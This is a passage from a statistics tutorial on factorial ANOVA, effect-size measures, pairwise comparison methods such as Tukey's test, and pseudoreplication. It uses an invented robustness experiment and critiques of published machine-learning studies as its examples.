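Sums of squares are not directly comparable because they can have different degrees of freedom, the number of values that are free to vary. The three architecture effects must sum to zero, so they have two degrees of freedom, and the two dataset effects have one for the same reason. The interaction has 2 × 1 = 2. Each of the six cells contains four runs, with three free deviations from the cell mean, so error has 6 × 3 = 18. Dividing a sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square.

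| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 48 | 2 | 24 | 3.6 | 0.048 |
| Dataset | 1,176 | 1 | 1,176 | 176.4 | < 0.001 |
| Interaction | 112 | 2 | 56 | 8.4 | 0.003 |
| Error | 120 | 18 | 6.67 | | |
| Total | 1,456 | 23 | | | |

The error mean square, 6.67, estimates the variance between runs in the same cell, and its square root, 2.6 points, is the standard deviation. Even without a real interaction, the cell means would show a small apparent one, because each is an average of only four noisy runs. The interaction mean square would then also estimate the variance between runs, and F, the interaction mean square divided by the error mean square, would be around 1. A real interaction makes F larger.

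The p-value is the probability of an F at least this large if the effect were absent and the model's assumptions held. Computing it usually requires software, but with two numerator and m denominator degrees of freedom it is simply p = (1 + 2F/m)^(−m/2). For the interaction this is (1 + 16.8/18)⁻⁹ = 0.003, and for architecture it is 1.4⁻⁹ = 0.048.

### Why the interaction comes first

A reader who looked only at the architecture row (p = 0.048) and the means of 45, 48 and 48 for A, B and C would conclude that B and C are equally robust and A is worse. That conclusion doesn't hold on either dataset, because C leads B by 4 points on dataset 1 and A leads C by 2 points on dataset 2.

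The tie between B and C also depends on the mix of datasets. If the experimenter had used two datasets like the first and one like the second, the means would have been 46.7 for A, 50 for B and 51.3 for C, and C would have looked best. When the interaction is large, a main effect depends on which levels the experimenter chose.

This is why the interaction row comes first. If there is no interaction, the main effect describes every dataset and its larger samples make it precise. If there is one, the next step is to test the simple effects, as Mondal and Kumar also recommend. Here that means comparing the three architectures on each dataset separately, using the same error mean square:

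| | Sum of squares | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures on dataset 1 | 128 | 9.6 | 0.001 |
| Architectures on dataset 2 | 32 | 2.4 | 0.12 |

The two sums of squares divide the same variation as the main effect and the interaction, but in a more useful way. They add up to 160, which is 48 for the main effect plus 112 for the interaction.

C falls from best on dataset 1 to worst on dataset 2, so "C is more robust" can't stand without naming a dataset. However, the experiment supports the two halves of that description unequally. The architectures clearly differ on dataset 1. On dataset 2 the differences are small enough to be chance, so C may not really be the worst there. The safe conclusion is that C's lead on dataset 1 does not carry over to dataset 2. (Tukey's test can show which pairs of architectures differ.)

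Nearly all of the interaction comes from C. C scores 6 points above the average of A and B on dataset 1 (58 − 52) and 3 points below it on dataset 2 (38 − 41), a change of 9 points. This change accounts for 108 of the interaction's sum of squares, which is 112. The other 4 come from B's lead over A, which shrinks from 4 points to 2. If the experimenter picked out C after seeing the results, this split is best treated as a description, because a p-value for a comparison chosen that way would be too small.

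Some main effects can still be interpreted when there is an interaction. Moving from dataset 1 to dataset 2 lowers A's score by 10 points, B's by 12 and C's by 20. The drops differ, but dataset 2 is harder for all three, so the dataset row can be interpreted largely as it stands.

### Three measures of the interaction's size

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the number of runs, so papers usually report an effect size too. Three measures of effect size are common, and their values for this interaction are very different.

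| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Eta squared (η²) | 112 / 1,456 | 0.077 |
| Partial eta squared | 112 / (112 + 120) | 0.48 |
| Omega squared (ω²) | (112 − 2 × 6.67) / (1,456 + 6.67) | 0.067 |

Eta squared is the interaction's share of the total variation. It is small here mainly because dataset 2 is much harder than dataset 1, and that difference accounts for 81% of the total. Partial eta squared leaves out the other effects and compares the interaction only with error. If the two datasets had been equally hard on average, with the same interaction and the same spread between runs, eta squared would have been 112/280 = 0.40 and partial eta squared would still have been 0.48.

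Both measures are valid. Eta squared is suitable for ranking the sources of variation within one experiment, while partial eta squared shows how clearly the interaction stands out from the differences between runs. A partial eta squared of 0.48 does not mean that the interaction explains 48% of the total variation. Partial values for several effects can add up to more than 1, as they do in this experiment: 0.29 for architecture, 0.91 for dataset and 0.48 for the interaction.

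Omega squared corrects a bias in eta squared. Even with no real interaction, chance would contribute about one error mean square per degree of freedom to its sum of squares, here 2 × 6.67 = 13.3, and omega squared subtracts this. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains that eta squared describes the sample, while omega squared is a less biased estimate for the population, and that the difference is usually small and shrinks as samples grow. The correction is larger for the partial version, which falls from 0.48 to 0.38 in this example.

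The correction can be large in small experiments. *Moisture Preparation and Bending Performance of Metal Plate Connected C24 Spruce Members*, a study of timber joints with two or three specimens per cell, reports an omega squared of 0.048 for the type of connector. The eta squared calculated from its sums of squares is 0.076. The study also warns that omega squared can't be compared directly with partial eta squared, and that the correction doesn't remove confounding, such as when architectures are trained with different settings.

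### Three factors

A model with three factors, such as architecture, dataset and training method, has three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. *How to analyze data in a factorial design?* (Umlauft, 2018) describes the extension to more factors as splitting the index that labels the groups into one index per factor.

Suppose the experimenter repeats the invented experiment with a second method of adversarial training. There are now 12 cells and 48 runs:

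| Source | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 2 |
| Dataset | 1 |
| Training method | 1 |
| Architecture × dataset | 2 |
| Architecture × method | 2 |
| Dataset × method | 1 |
| Architecture × dataset × method | 2 |
| Error | 36 |

A three-way interaction means that a two-way interaction changes between levels of the third factor. Under the first training method, C's lead over the average of A and B changes by 9 points between the datasets. If it changed by only 1 point under the second method, the 8-point difference would be part of the three-way interaction, and C's weakness on dataset 2 would be largely specific to the first training method.

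As before, the experimenter starts with the highest-order interaction. If the three-way interaction is large, the experimenter looks at the architecture-by-dataset table for each training method. If it is negligible, the experimenter looks at the two-way interactions, and then at the main effects of any factors that do not interact.

The number of tests grows with the number of factors, from three tests with two factors to seven with three and 15 with four. If no effect exists and the tests are roughly independent, seven tests at the 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. An experimenter who cares mainly about the architecture × dataset interaction should name that test in advance.

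### Too few runs per cell

With a single run per cell, the invented experiment would have six scores. Estimating the grand mean, the architecture and dataset effects, and their interaction would use all six degrees of freedom, leaving none for error. If C scored 58 on dataset 1 and 38 on dataset 2, nobody could tell whether C interacts with the dataset or had one lucky run and one unlucky one.

The usual solution is to assume that the interaction is zero and use its mean square as the error term. If the six scores equaled the cell means above, the sums of squares would be 12 for architecture, 294 for dataset and 28 for the interaction. The F for architecture would be (12/2)/(28/2) = 0.43, with p = 0.70. The real interaction now counts as noise and hides any effect smaller than it. Mondal and Kumar cite a test for interaction in tables with one observation per cell, but such tests generally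 have to assume a particular pattern of interaction and can miss others.

In a larger design, the same problem affects only the highest-order interaction. With three factors and one run per cell, the three-way interaction can't be separated from error, but the experimenter can still test the two-way interactions if the three-way interaction is small. Mamede and colleagues used a design of this type for their 60 deepfake detectors.

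Two runs per cell make it possible to test for an interaction, but are often too few to detect one. With the same cell means and error mean square, two runs per cell would give the invented interaction an F of 4.2 on 2 and 6 degrees of freedom (p = 0.07). An experimenter might then drop the interaction and report that B and C are equally robust. The timber study avoids this mistake by presenting its model without the interaction as a convenient description and stating that two or three specimens per cell can't rule out an important interaction.

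### What the F test assumes

The F test assumes that the errors are independent, have the same variance in every cell, and follow a normal distribution. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

Dependence between observations is the most damaging violation of the ANOVA assumptions. Suppose the experimenter attacks each of the 24 networks with five random restarts, gets nearly the same accuracy each time, and enters all five results as separate runs. This multiplies every sum of squares by five but raises the error degrees of freedom proportionally more, from 18 to 114. The F for architecture goes from 3.6 to 22.8, and its p-value falls from 0.048 to about 5 in a billion, although the experimenter has trained no new network. Counting test images, or several checkpoints of one training run, as replicates has the same effect, and the error grows as more are counted.

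Unequal variances matter much less if every cell has the same number of runs. The reason is that the error mean square gives more weight to larger cells. Take two groups, one with a variance of 1 between runs and the other with a variance of 9:

| Runs in the low-variance group | Runs in the high-variance group | Variance of the difference that the F test assumes | True variance of the difference |
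|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.90 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.43 | 1.00 |

When the groups are the same size, the two figures agree. When the smaller group has the larger variance, the test underestimates the noise and gives too many false positives. When the larger group has the larger variance, the test overestimates the noise, so it gives too few false positives and misses real effects.

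Simulation results match this arithmetic. Blanca, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) simulated two groups, each measured under three conditions, in *Guidance for data analysis in split-plot designs when parametric assumptions are violated*. They covered 5,250 situations with no real effect, so a 5% test should give false positives 5% of the time. For the difference between groups of equal size, the F test's false positive rate was between 3.6% and 7.3%, even with skewed data and one variance five times the other. With unequal groups, the rate fell as low as 0.4% when the larger group had the larger variance and rose as high as 19.7% when the smaller group did. For the interaction, it reached 26.5%.

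Umlauft simulated the interaction test in a design with two levels of one factor and five of the other. The F test did well in larger samples if there were no outliers and variance was not linked to cell size. With small and moderate samples, tests at the 0.5% level erred in both directions described above. Mondal and Kumar review earlier studies that found too many false positives with the classical F test under unequal variances, but they found too few in their own simulations of very unequal cells. These results need not conflict, because the direction of the error depends on which cells are larger.

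Some alternatives to the F test allow for unequal variances. Umlauft got the best results from permutation tests, which shuffle the scores among the cells many times and check how often the shuffled data give a statistic as extreme as the real one. Hahn, Konietschke and Salmaso (2013), in *A comparison of efficient permutation tests for unbalanced ANOVA*, tried several of these tests in two-by-two designs. Unequal variances made little difference with cells of equal size, but when the smallest cells had the largest variance, false-positive rates rose to as much as 8% with symmetric errors and 10% with skewed ones. Mondal and Kumar instead find the critical value by simulating new data with each cell's own variance. In tests of main effects in a model without interaction, this kept false-positive rates between 4% and 7% even when the variances differed a hundredfold.

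Robustness experiments may well need this protection. In Huang's experiment, the largest variance of clean accuracy among the nine cells was 28 times the smallest, whereas Blanca and colleagues considered ratios no higher than five. The simplest precaution is to plan the same number of runs for every cell and to replace any run that fails for reasons unrelated to the treatment, such as a power cut.

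Normality matters least, since the F test compares averages, and averages are closer to normal than single scores. The exception is outliers, such as a training run that collapses. If one run of B on dataset 1 had scored 17 instead of 57, the error mean square would have risen from 6.67 to 60, and the F for the interaction would have fallen from 8.4 to 2.7. If B is prone to collapse, dropping such a run would hide that finding. Reporting the collapses separately, along with the results with and without them, avoids this. Accuracies close to 0 or 100% are also skewed and vary less, and a logistic model often fits counts of successes better.

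When the same network provides several scores, for example under three attacks, those scores share that network's random variation, so the model needs a separate error term for comparisons within networks. The usual test then makes a fourth assumption, sphericity, which means that the difference between two attacks has the same variance across networks for every pair of attacks. When Blanca and colleagues severely violated this assumption, the ordinary F test for conditions had a false positive rate of up to 13.9%, even with equal groups. The Greenhouse-Geisser and Huynh-Feldt corrections, which reduce the degrees of freedom, brought the rate close to 5% in most cases.

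### Two uses outside robustness

Tissue slides are too large for a language model to process whole, so researchers cut out patches. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* varied the patches' size, magnification and number, and whether the model judged them all together or separately, with a majority vote deciding the answer. It tested GPT-5 in the resulting 72 configurations on 20 slides from each of five benchmarks. Because the configurations reused slides, the observations were not independent, so the study used ANOVA only to rank the factors.

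Some configurations shared answers as well as slides. For majority voting, the scores for 10 and 20 patches came from subsets of the answers for 30, so the three scores differ less than scores from three separate runs would. The study ranked the factors by omega squared but treated most of the ranking as provisional, because a search through five benchmarks and many interactions will turn up some patterns by chance. Only showing the patches together had an effect that was both large and consistent, so the study carried forward that factor alone. On all 934 questions, showing the patches together beat majority voting on every benchmark, by 2.1 to 12.5 points.

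In a second ANOVA, on 36 configurations that all showed the patches together, patch size and magnification mattered most. Their interaction explained more than 5% of the variation on only three benchmarks (7%, 7% and 14%). The unexplained share ranged from 12% for identifying organs to 80% for grading cancer, and the study attributes the high share for grading to the difficulty of the task. The three-way interaction could also contribute, because the model includes only two-way interactions and each configuration has one average score, which leaves the three-way interaction in the unexplained share.

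Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli (2025), in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied whether some ways of altering a program's input work especially well in sequence. Fuzzing finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs, and their fuzzer had 32 ways of altering an input. The two factors were the first and second alteration, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells. The response was the number of inputs that reached new parts of the program, with 20 replicate trials for each program.

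The interaction was significant at p < 0.0001 in all nine programs they analysed. They warn against reading this as 1,024 findings. The F test rejects the single hypothesis that every γᵢⱼ is zero, so it shows that some pairs interact but not which ones. Testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 51 false positives even if no pair interacted. Similarly, in the smaller invented experiment, p = 0.003 alone isn't enough to single out C.

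Kitsios and colleagues also left out four of their original 13 programs because the independence assumption seemed to fail. The fuzzer keeps successful inputs and alters them again, so one pair's success can help another. The researchers checked for dependence by plotting the model's errors against its predictions. Such a plot can easily miss dependence, though it is good at showing unequal variances, which they found in three of the nine remaining programs. In a model with a separate mean for every cell, the errors average zero in each cell whether or not the trials are independent. The fuzzer reused its inputs in all 13 programs, which is better evidence about dependence than the plot.

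The size of the interaction varied greatly between programs. Kitsios and colleagues measured it by the gain in adjusted R², the share of variation that a model explains after a penalty for its number of terms. Including the interaction raised adjusted R² from 0.585 to 0.811 for the text-search library RE2, but only from 0.349 to 0.350 for the database SQLite. The SQLite figure is hard to reconcile with p < 0.0001. In an ordinary F test with 1,024 cells and 20 trials in each, a gain this small implies an F of about 1.03, which could easily arise by chance. Their adjustment for unequal variances in some programs may explain the p-value, but the evidence for an interaction is much weaker in SQLite than in RE2.

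## Tukey's test and other pairwise comparisons

A significant F test shows that some models differ, but not which ones. Comparing every pair with a t test at the 5% level makes false positives likely when there are many models. Thirteen models make 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally robust and the 78 tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁷⁸ = 0.98.

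This probability is the family-wise error rate, and the "family" is the set of tests it covers. The true rate for 78 pairs is below 0.98 because the tests are not independent. If one model scores too high by chance, all 12 of its comparisons are distorted, so false positives tend to occur together. OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means* gives a rate of about 0.70 for 12 equal means, which is lower than the 0.97 that 66 independent tests would give but still far too high.

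The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 78 pairs needs a p-value below 0.00064. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that the correction is stricter than necessary when the tests have strong positive dependence. Tukey's test is less strict because it accounts for how comparisons among the same means overlap.

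### The studentized range

Suppose an experimenter trains k models n times each. The studentized range is the gap between the highest and lowest mean, divided by the estimated standard error of a single mean:

q = (highest mean − lowest mean) / √(error mean square / n)

If all the true means are equal, the distribution of q depends only on k and the error degrees of freedom. Software and printed tables give the critical value q(k, df), which q then exceeds only 5% of the time. Multiplying it by the standard error gives the honestly significant difference (HSD):

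HSD = q(k, df) × √(error mean square / n)

Tukey's test counts two models as different if their means differ by more than the honestly significant difference (HSD). If all the models are equally robust, the highest and lowest means differ by more than the HSD 5% of the time. No other pair can be further apart, so the chance of finding at least one false difference among all the pairs is also 5%.

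The argument also works when the models are not equally robust. Each observed mean is a true mean plus an error, and the errors vary like the means of equally robust models. With 95% probability, no two errors differ by more than the HSD, so every observed difference lies within one HSD of the true difference. The intervals "observed difference ± HSD" are therefore simultaneous, meaning that all of them contain their true differences with 95% probability. Real Statistics' *Basic Concepts* adds that the 5% error rate applies to the largest difference, so the test is conservative for every other pair.

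The critical value grows slowly with the number of models. With 13 models and four runs each, two models must differ by about 5.0 standard errors to be significantly different under Tukey's test, and by 5.2 under Bonferroni. A single pair chosen in advance would need to differ by only 2.9.

### The invented experiment

The invented experiment had four runs per cell and an error mean square of 6.67 on 18 degrees of freedom. For the three architectures within one dataset, q(3, 18) = 3.61, so HSD = 3.61 × √(6.67/4) = 4.66 points.

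| | Difference on dataset 1 | Interval | Difference on dataset 2 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | +4 | −0.7 to 8.7 | +2 | −2.7 to 6.7 |
| C − B | +4 | −0.7 to 8.7 | −4 | −8.7 to 0.7 |
| C − A | +8 | 3.3 to 12.7 | −2 | −6.7 to 2.7 |

Only C's lead over A on dataset 1 is significant. Uncorrected t tests, which need a difference of 3.84 points, would have given four significant pairs.

On dataset 1, A and C differ significantly, but B does not differ significantly from either. These results are consistent, because a non-significant difference does not mean that two models are equal. The interval for C − B runs from −0.7 to 8.7, so C could be far better than B or slightly worse.

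These calculations treat each dataset as a separate family with its own 5% error rate, so the chance of a false positive somewhere in the experiment could be as high as 10%. Treating all six cells as one family limits that chance to 5%. The critical value rises to q(6, 18) = 4.49 and the HSD to 5.8 points, but C's lead over A on dataset 1 is still significant.

However, nine of the 15 pairs in this larger family compare cells on different datasets. Six of those also change the architecture, such as A on dataset 1 against C on dataset 2, and few people would want to know that difference. An experimenter who tests only the six pairs within datasets can use Bonferroni, which requires a difference of 5.4 points for significance. Either family is defensible if the experimenter chooses it before seeing the results.

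### When the F test and Tukey's test disagree

Averaged over the two datasets, A scored 45 and B and C both scored 48. Each mean now comes from eight runs, so HSD = 3.61 × √(6.67/8) = 3.30. The largest difference is 3 points, so no pair differs significantly, although the F test for architecture gave p = 0.048.

Tukey's test uses only the highest and lowest means, whereas the F test uses every mean's distance from the grand mean. B and C are both 3 points above A, which is stronger evidence of a difference than if only one of them were. If B had scored 46.5, halfway between A and C, the range would still have been 3 points, but F would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.7 (p = 0.09). The significant F test therefore supports the claim that A is less robust than the average of B and C, but not a claim about any single pair.

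Scheffé's method can test that claim directly. It covers every contrast, meaning every comparison between weighted averages of the means, including those the experimenter thinks of after seeing the data. A contrast is significant if it exceeds its standard error times √((k − 1) × F\*), where F\* is the 5% critical value of the F test, here 3.55. The standard error of A against the average of B and C is √(6.67 × (1/8 + 1/16)) = 1.12 points, so the threshold is 2.98 points, which the observed difference of 3 points just exceeds. The F test is significant exactly when at least one contrast passes Scheffé's test. Because Scheffé's method covers so many contrasts, its threshold for simple pairs is higher than Tukey's, 3.44 points here against 3.30.

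C's lead over the average of A and B falls by 9 points between the datasets. Scheffé's method also gives a valid interval for this change, even if the experimenter picked out C after seeing the results. The change has a standard error of 2.24 points and the interaction has two degrees of freedom, so the interval is 9 ± 5.96, or about 3 to 15 points. This is good evidence that C depends on the dataset more than A and B do, even though Tukey's test finds no significant difference on dataset 2.

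### Whether a significant F test must come first

Tukey's test controls the family-wise error rate by itself, so it doesn't need to follow a significant F test, although many researchers run it only then. Requiring a significant F test can only remove findings. For example, if the averages had been 45, 46.7 and 48.4, the F test would have given p = 0.053, but the 3.4-point difference between A and C would still have exceeded the HSD of 3.30. Hemerik presents the studentized range as an alternative to the F test for testing whether all means are equal, and notes that it has more power in some cases where few of the means differ.

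Fisher's least significant difference procedure runs uncorrected t tests only if the F test is significant. With three models, this controls the family-wise error rate. If all three are equal, the F test limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. Only one false positive is possible if just two are equal.

The protection fails with more models. If 12 of 13 models are equally robust and the other is much weaker, the weak model makes the F test significant almost every time. The experimenter then runs 66 unprotected tests among the 12 equal models, and the chance of a false positive is back to about 0.70.

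### Other ways to compare means

Several methods suit designs or questions that Tukey's test does not. The table gives the smallest significant difference on dataset 1 for each.

| Method | Used for | Threshold in points |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected t test | One pair chosen in advance | 3.8 |
| Dunnett | Each model against one baseline | 4.4 |
| Tukey | All pairs | 4.7 |
| Scheffé | Any contrast, even one chosen afterwards | 4.9 |
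| Games-Howell | All pairs, with unequal variances | 5.6 |

Dunnett's test suits a paper that proposes a new defence and compares it with existing ones. With 13 models, it makes 12 comparisons instead of the 78 needed to compare every pair. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for multiple comparisons in One-Way ANOVA* also lists Hsu's MCB, which compares each model with the best of the others. It suits a leaderboard, where readers want to know which entries could plausibly be first.

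The Tukey-Kramer method handles unequal numbers of runs. It replaces the standard error √(error mean square / n) with

√((error mean square / 2) × (1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ))

so each pair has its own threshold. If C had only two runs on dataset 1 and the error mean square stayed the same, its lead over A would need to exceed 5.8 points instead of 4.7.

The Games-Howell method allows for unequal variances by using only the variances of the two models being compared, instead of an error mean square pooled over all cells. In the invented experiment every cell has the same variance, so this has no advantage, and the threshold rises to 5.6 because each comparison has only six degrees of freedom. When the variances differ, the pooled value is too large for some pairs and too small for others, so Games-Howell is the better choice, though its variance estimates are imprecise with four runs per cell.

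Holm's method works with p-values from any valid tests. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. On dataset 1 the p-values from ordinary t tests are 0.0004, 0.042 and 0.042. The first is below 0.05/3 = 0.017, but the second is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, so again only C − A is significant. Holm's method detects every difference that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more. Hemerik warns that it has low power for comparing all pairs of means, because it ignores the dependence between the comparisons.

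A stepwise version of Tukey's test, the Tukey-Welsch procedure, can find more differences. It first compares the range of all the means with the usual HSD. If the range is significant, it tests smaller groups of means, using smaller critical values of q. On dataset 1 the range of 8 points is significant, and each pair then needs a difference of only 3.84 points. Both 4-point gaps exceed this, so all three architectures differ significantly. On dataset 2 the range is 4 points, less than the HSD of 4.66, so the procedure stops without finding any significant differences. The procedure does not give simultaneous intervals of the simple "difference ± HSD" form, so it suits an experimenter who needs to know which models differ, but not by how much.

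### Ranks over several datasets

If a claim is about datasets in general, the datasets are the sample. Scores may not be comparable across datasets, since a 5-point lead can be large on one and trivial on another. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) recommends comparing several classifiers over many datasets with the Friedman test, followed by pairwise tests. Demšar found that the conclusions in many papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning between 1999 and 2003 were based on a matrix of separate tests on all pairs of classifiers.

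The Friedman test ranks the models on each dataset, averages each model's ranks, and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would produce. The Nemenyi test then compares the pairs. With k models and N datasets, two average ranks differ significantly if the gap exceeds

q(k, ∞) × √(k(k + 1) / (12N))

This has the same form as the HSD, but with infinite degrees of freedom because the variance of ranks is known rather than estimated.

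Comparing average ranks requires many datasets. In the invented experiment, with three architectures and two datasets, the critical gap is 3.31 × √(12/24) = 2.34. Average ranks between 1 and 3 can't differ by more than 2, so no difference could have been significant. Ranking also discards the size of a lead, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20.

A more serious objection, raised by Benavoli and colleagues in 2016, is that the comparison of two models depends on which other models are in the study. Suppose X and Y each beat the other on 10 of 20 datasets. Compared alone, they have the same average rank. Now add three models that fall between X and Y wherever X wins, and below both wherever Y wins. X is then first on ten datasets and second on ten, for an average rank of 1.5. Y is fifth on ten and first on ten, for an average of 3.0. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the Nemenyi test's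 critical gap for five models, 1.36, so X is now significantly better than Y, although neither model's scores have changed.

To avoid this, an experimenter can compare each pair using only those two models' scores, for instance with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and correct the p-values with Holm's method. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) also presents more powerful procedures than Nemenyi's for comparing all pairs.

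### What published studies count as an observation

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix a wrong error term. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) attacked a system that chooses which health questions to ask a person and then predicts whether that person will die within four years. Average success rates for the six attacks ranged from 33.1% for FGSM, which changes the answers in a single step, to 64.7% for AutoAttack. A one-way ANOVA gave F(5, 99) = 6.06, p = 0.0001 and an eta squared of 0.234, and Tukey's test found four of the 15 pairs significantly different.

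The degrees of freedom imply 105 observations. AutoAttack has seven, C&W has 14, and FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool have 21 each. These are multiples of seven because Liu ran each attack at seven budgets, using up to three code libraries. Each observation is therefore the success rate of one attack, in one library, at one budget, across 1,000 people. All 105 come from one trained system, so none is a replicate.

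Liu's one-way ANOVA leaves out the budget, so the effect of raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 ends up in the error term. Over that range, FGSM's success rate rose from 18% to 57%. The standard deviations Liu reports imply an error standard deviation of about 16 points, whereas the sampling error of a success rate over 1,000 people is at most 1.6. Most of the error term is therefore variation Liu introduced deliberately by changing the budget, and it can hide real differences between attacks. Liu reports that AutoAttack had the highest success rate at every budget. Its average was 20.1 points above PGD's, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

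The observations are not independent, because they share one system and different libraries' versions of the same attack are nearly duplicates. The p-value of 0.0001 therefore has no clear interpretation. Eta squared is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how widely the chosen budgets are spread.

The unequal group sizes also affect which pairs are significant. DeepFool's 15.7-point lead over FGSM is significant, while AutoAttack's 20.1-point lead over PGD is not. The Tukey-Kramer threshold is 14.2 points for two attacks with 21 observations each, and 20.1 points when one of them is AutoAttack, which has seven. Liu found the same four significant pairs using t tests with a Bonferroni correction, but these tests use the same observations, so the faults in the data affect them too.

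Liu also compares the libraries, but their averages are distorted because they cover different attacks. ART had a mean success rate of 48.5% and Foolbox 43.8%, but only ART's mean includes AutoAttack, the strongest attack. Without AutoAttack, ART's mean falls to 45.3%, which removes about two-thirds of the gap.

A better analysis would compare the attacks at the same budget and in the same library, though it would still describe only one trained system.

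Martínez Crespo, Ribes and colleagues (2026), in *QT-Net*, chose their units of analysis more carefully. They compared five neural network designs that predict properties of atoms in molecules, such as how many electrons belong to each atom. They divided the training molecules into five parts, trained each design five times with a different part left out each time, and repeated this with five different divisions. This gave 25 scores per design, all on the same held-out atoms. Scores within one division come from overlapping training data, so the researchers averaged the scores within each division, which left five per design.

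The researchers then used a repeated-measures ANOVA, which removes differences between divisions that affect all designs alike, followed by Tukey's test. The error term has 4 × 4 = 16 degrees of freedom, compared with 120 if all 125 scores had been treated as independent. The averaging may have been more cautious than necessary, since they found almost no correlation within divisions, but this mattered little because the differences were large.

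The two best designs scored 0.895 and 0.888 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The difference between them was not significant in Tukey's test (p = 0.90), but both were significantly better than the other three. The researchers chose the design that scored 0.888 because it needs less than half as much computation per batch as the top-scoring one.

One weakness is that Tukey's test pools the error variance across designs. The worst design's confidence interval was almost five times as wide as those of the best two, so its variance was about 20 times as large. Pooling therefore makes the threshold too high for comparing the two best designs. A Games-Howell test, which would use only those two designs' variances, would give a threshold of roughly 0.01. The observed gap of 0.007 is still smaller than that, so the difference is still not significant.

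The shared test set is a larger limitation. The five scores measure how much results vary with the training data, but not how much they would vary with other held-out atoms. Martínez Crespo and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the winning type of network is better in general. The winning networks also had seven layers, while two of the three losing designs had four, so depth may explain part of their lead.

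*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attacks on classifiers of tabular data, such as hospital records. Two attacks send many queries to the target, and five transfer from a source model. The study used z tests to compare success rates and Mann-Whitney tests, which work on ranks, to compare perturbation sizes. Holm's method suits this mix of tests. The study also reports effect sizes: Cohen's h for two proportions, and Cliff's delta, the probability that a value from one group exceeds a value from the other, minus the probability of the reverse.

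Effect sizes are useful because large samples make tiny differences statistically significant. On intensive-care records, the two query attacks succeeded in 99.1% and 98.3% of attempts, averaged over four target models. The difference is significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.008), but Cohen's h is only 0.07, well below 0.2, the conventional value for a small effect.

Even that p-value is doubtful. Itzhakev and colleagues attacked the same 1,000 records on each of the four targets, but their p-value matches a calculation that assumes 4,000 independent outcomes per attack. With 1,000 outcomes and the same success rates, the p-value would be 0.12 before any correction. Neither calculation is quite right, because neither accounts for both attacks using the same records, as a matched test would.

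The study measured perturbation sizes only for successful attacks, so each attack's average covers a different set of records. An attack that rarely succeeds may do so mainly on records that are easy to attack.

One of the study's results also conflicts with its own data. An overall test showed no significant differences in success rate among the five transfer attacks on a dataset of Twitter users, but the attack that chose features at random averaged 9% success over the four targets, while the best of the others averaged 78%. With 182 records, a gap that large can't plausibly be due to chance.

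## Averaging over images and image pairs

Attacking a network on 1,000 images gives 1,000 outcomes but only one replicate of its architecture, because the experimental unit is the training run. Testing more images still removes some of the noise from a comparison.

### What more images can and can't do

Suppose an experimenter trains two architectures r times each and attacks every network on the same m images. An outcome scores 100 if the network still classifies the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so averages are robust accuracies in per cent. Each score is a sum of five parts:

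score = model + run + image + model-by-image + residual

The model part is the architecture's true average. The run part is how far one training run lies above or below that average across all images. The image part is how easy the image is for every network, and the model-by-image part is how much easier or harder the image is for one architecture. The residual is whatever remains, such as one network doing worse on one image by chance.

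An architecture's average contains r run effects, m model-by-image effects and rm residuals, and the variance of each part is divided by its number. The image effects are the same for both architectures, so they cancel when the experimenter subtracts one average from the other. The other three parts are independent between the architectures, so their variances double:

variance of the difference = 2(run variance)/r + 2(model-by-image variance)/m + 2(residual variance)/(rm)

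The first term does not contain m, so testing more images can't reduce it. If the variances are 4 for runs (a standard deviation of 2 points), 400 for model-by-image effects and 1,600 for residuals, then five runs and 1,000 images give a variance of 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 3.04 and a standard error of 1.74 points.

| Runs per architecture | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | Unlimited images |
|---|---|---|---|
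| 1 | 3.46 | 2.90 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

With five runs, the standard error never falls below 1.26 points. Doubling the number of runs reduces it almost as much as testing ten times as many images.

An experimenter who trains each architecture once and counts the images as replicates leaves the run term out of the standard error. The calculated standard error is then 2.00 points with 1,000 images and 0.63 with 10,000, but the true values are 3.46 and 2.90. If the architectures are equally robust, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 26% of the time with 1,000 images and 67% with 10,000.

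Hurlbert (1984) named this error pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. It means testing for a treatment effect when the experimenter has not replicated the treatment, even with many samples, or when the replicates are not independent. The single strips of barley at Rothamsted had the same fault.

Using the same images for both architectures makes the comparison more precise. If half of all scores are 100, the total variance is 2,500, which leaves about 500 for the image effect. With a separate set of 1,000 images for each architecture, this effect would no longer cancel. It would add 2 × 500/1,000 = 1 to the variance of the difference and raise the standard error from 1.74 to 2.01. A comparison between datasets always includes this extra variance, because no image belongs to both.

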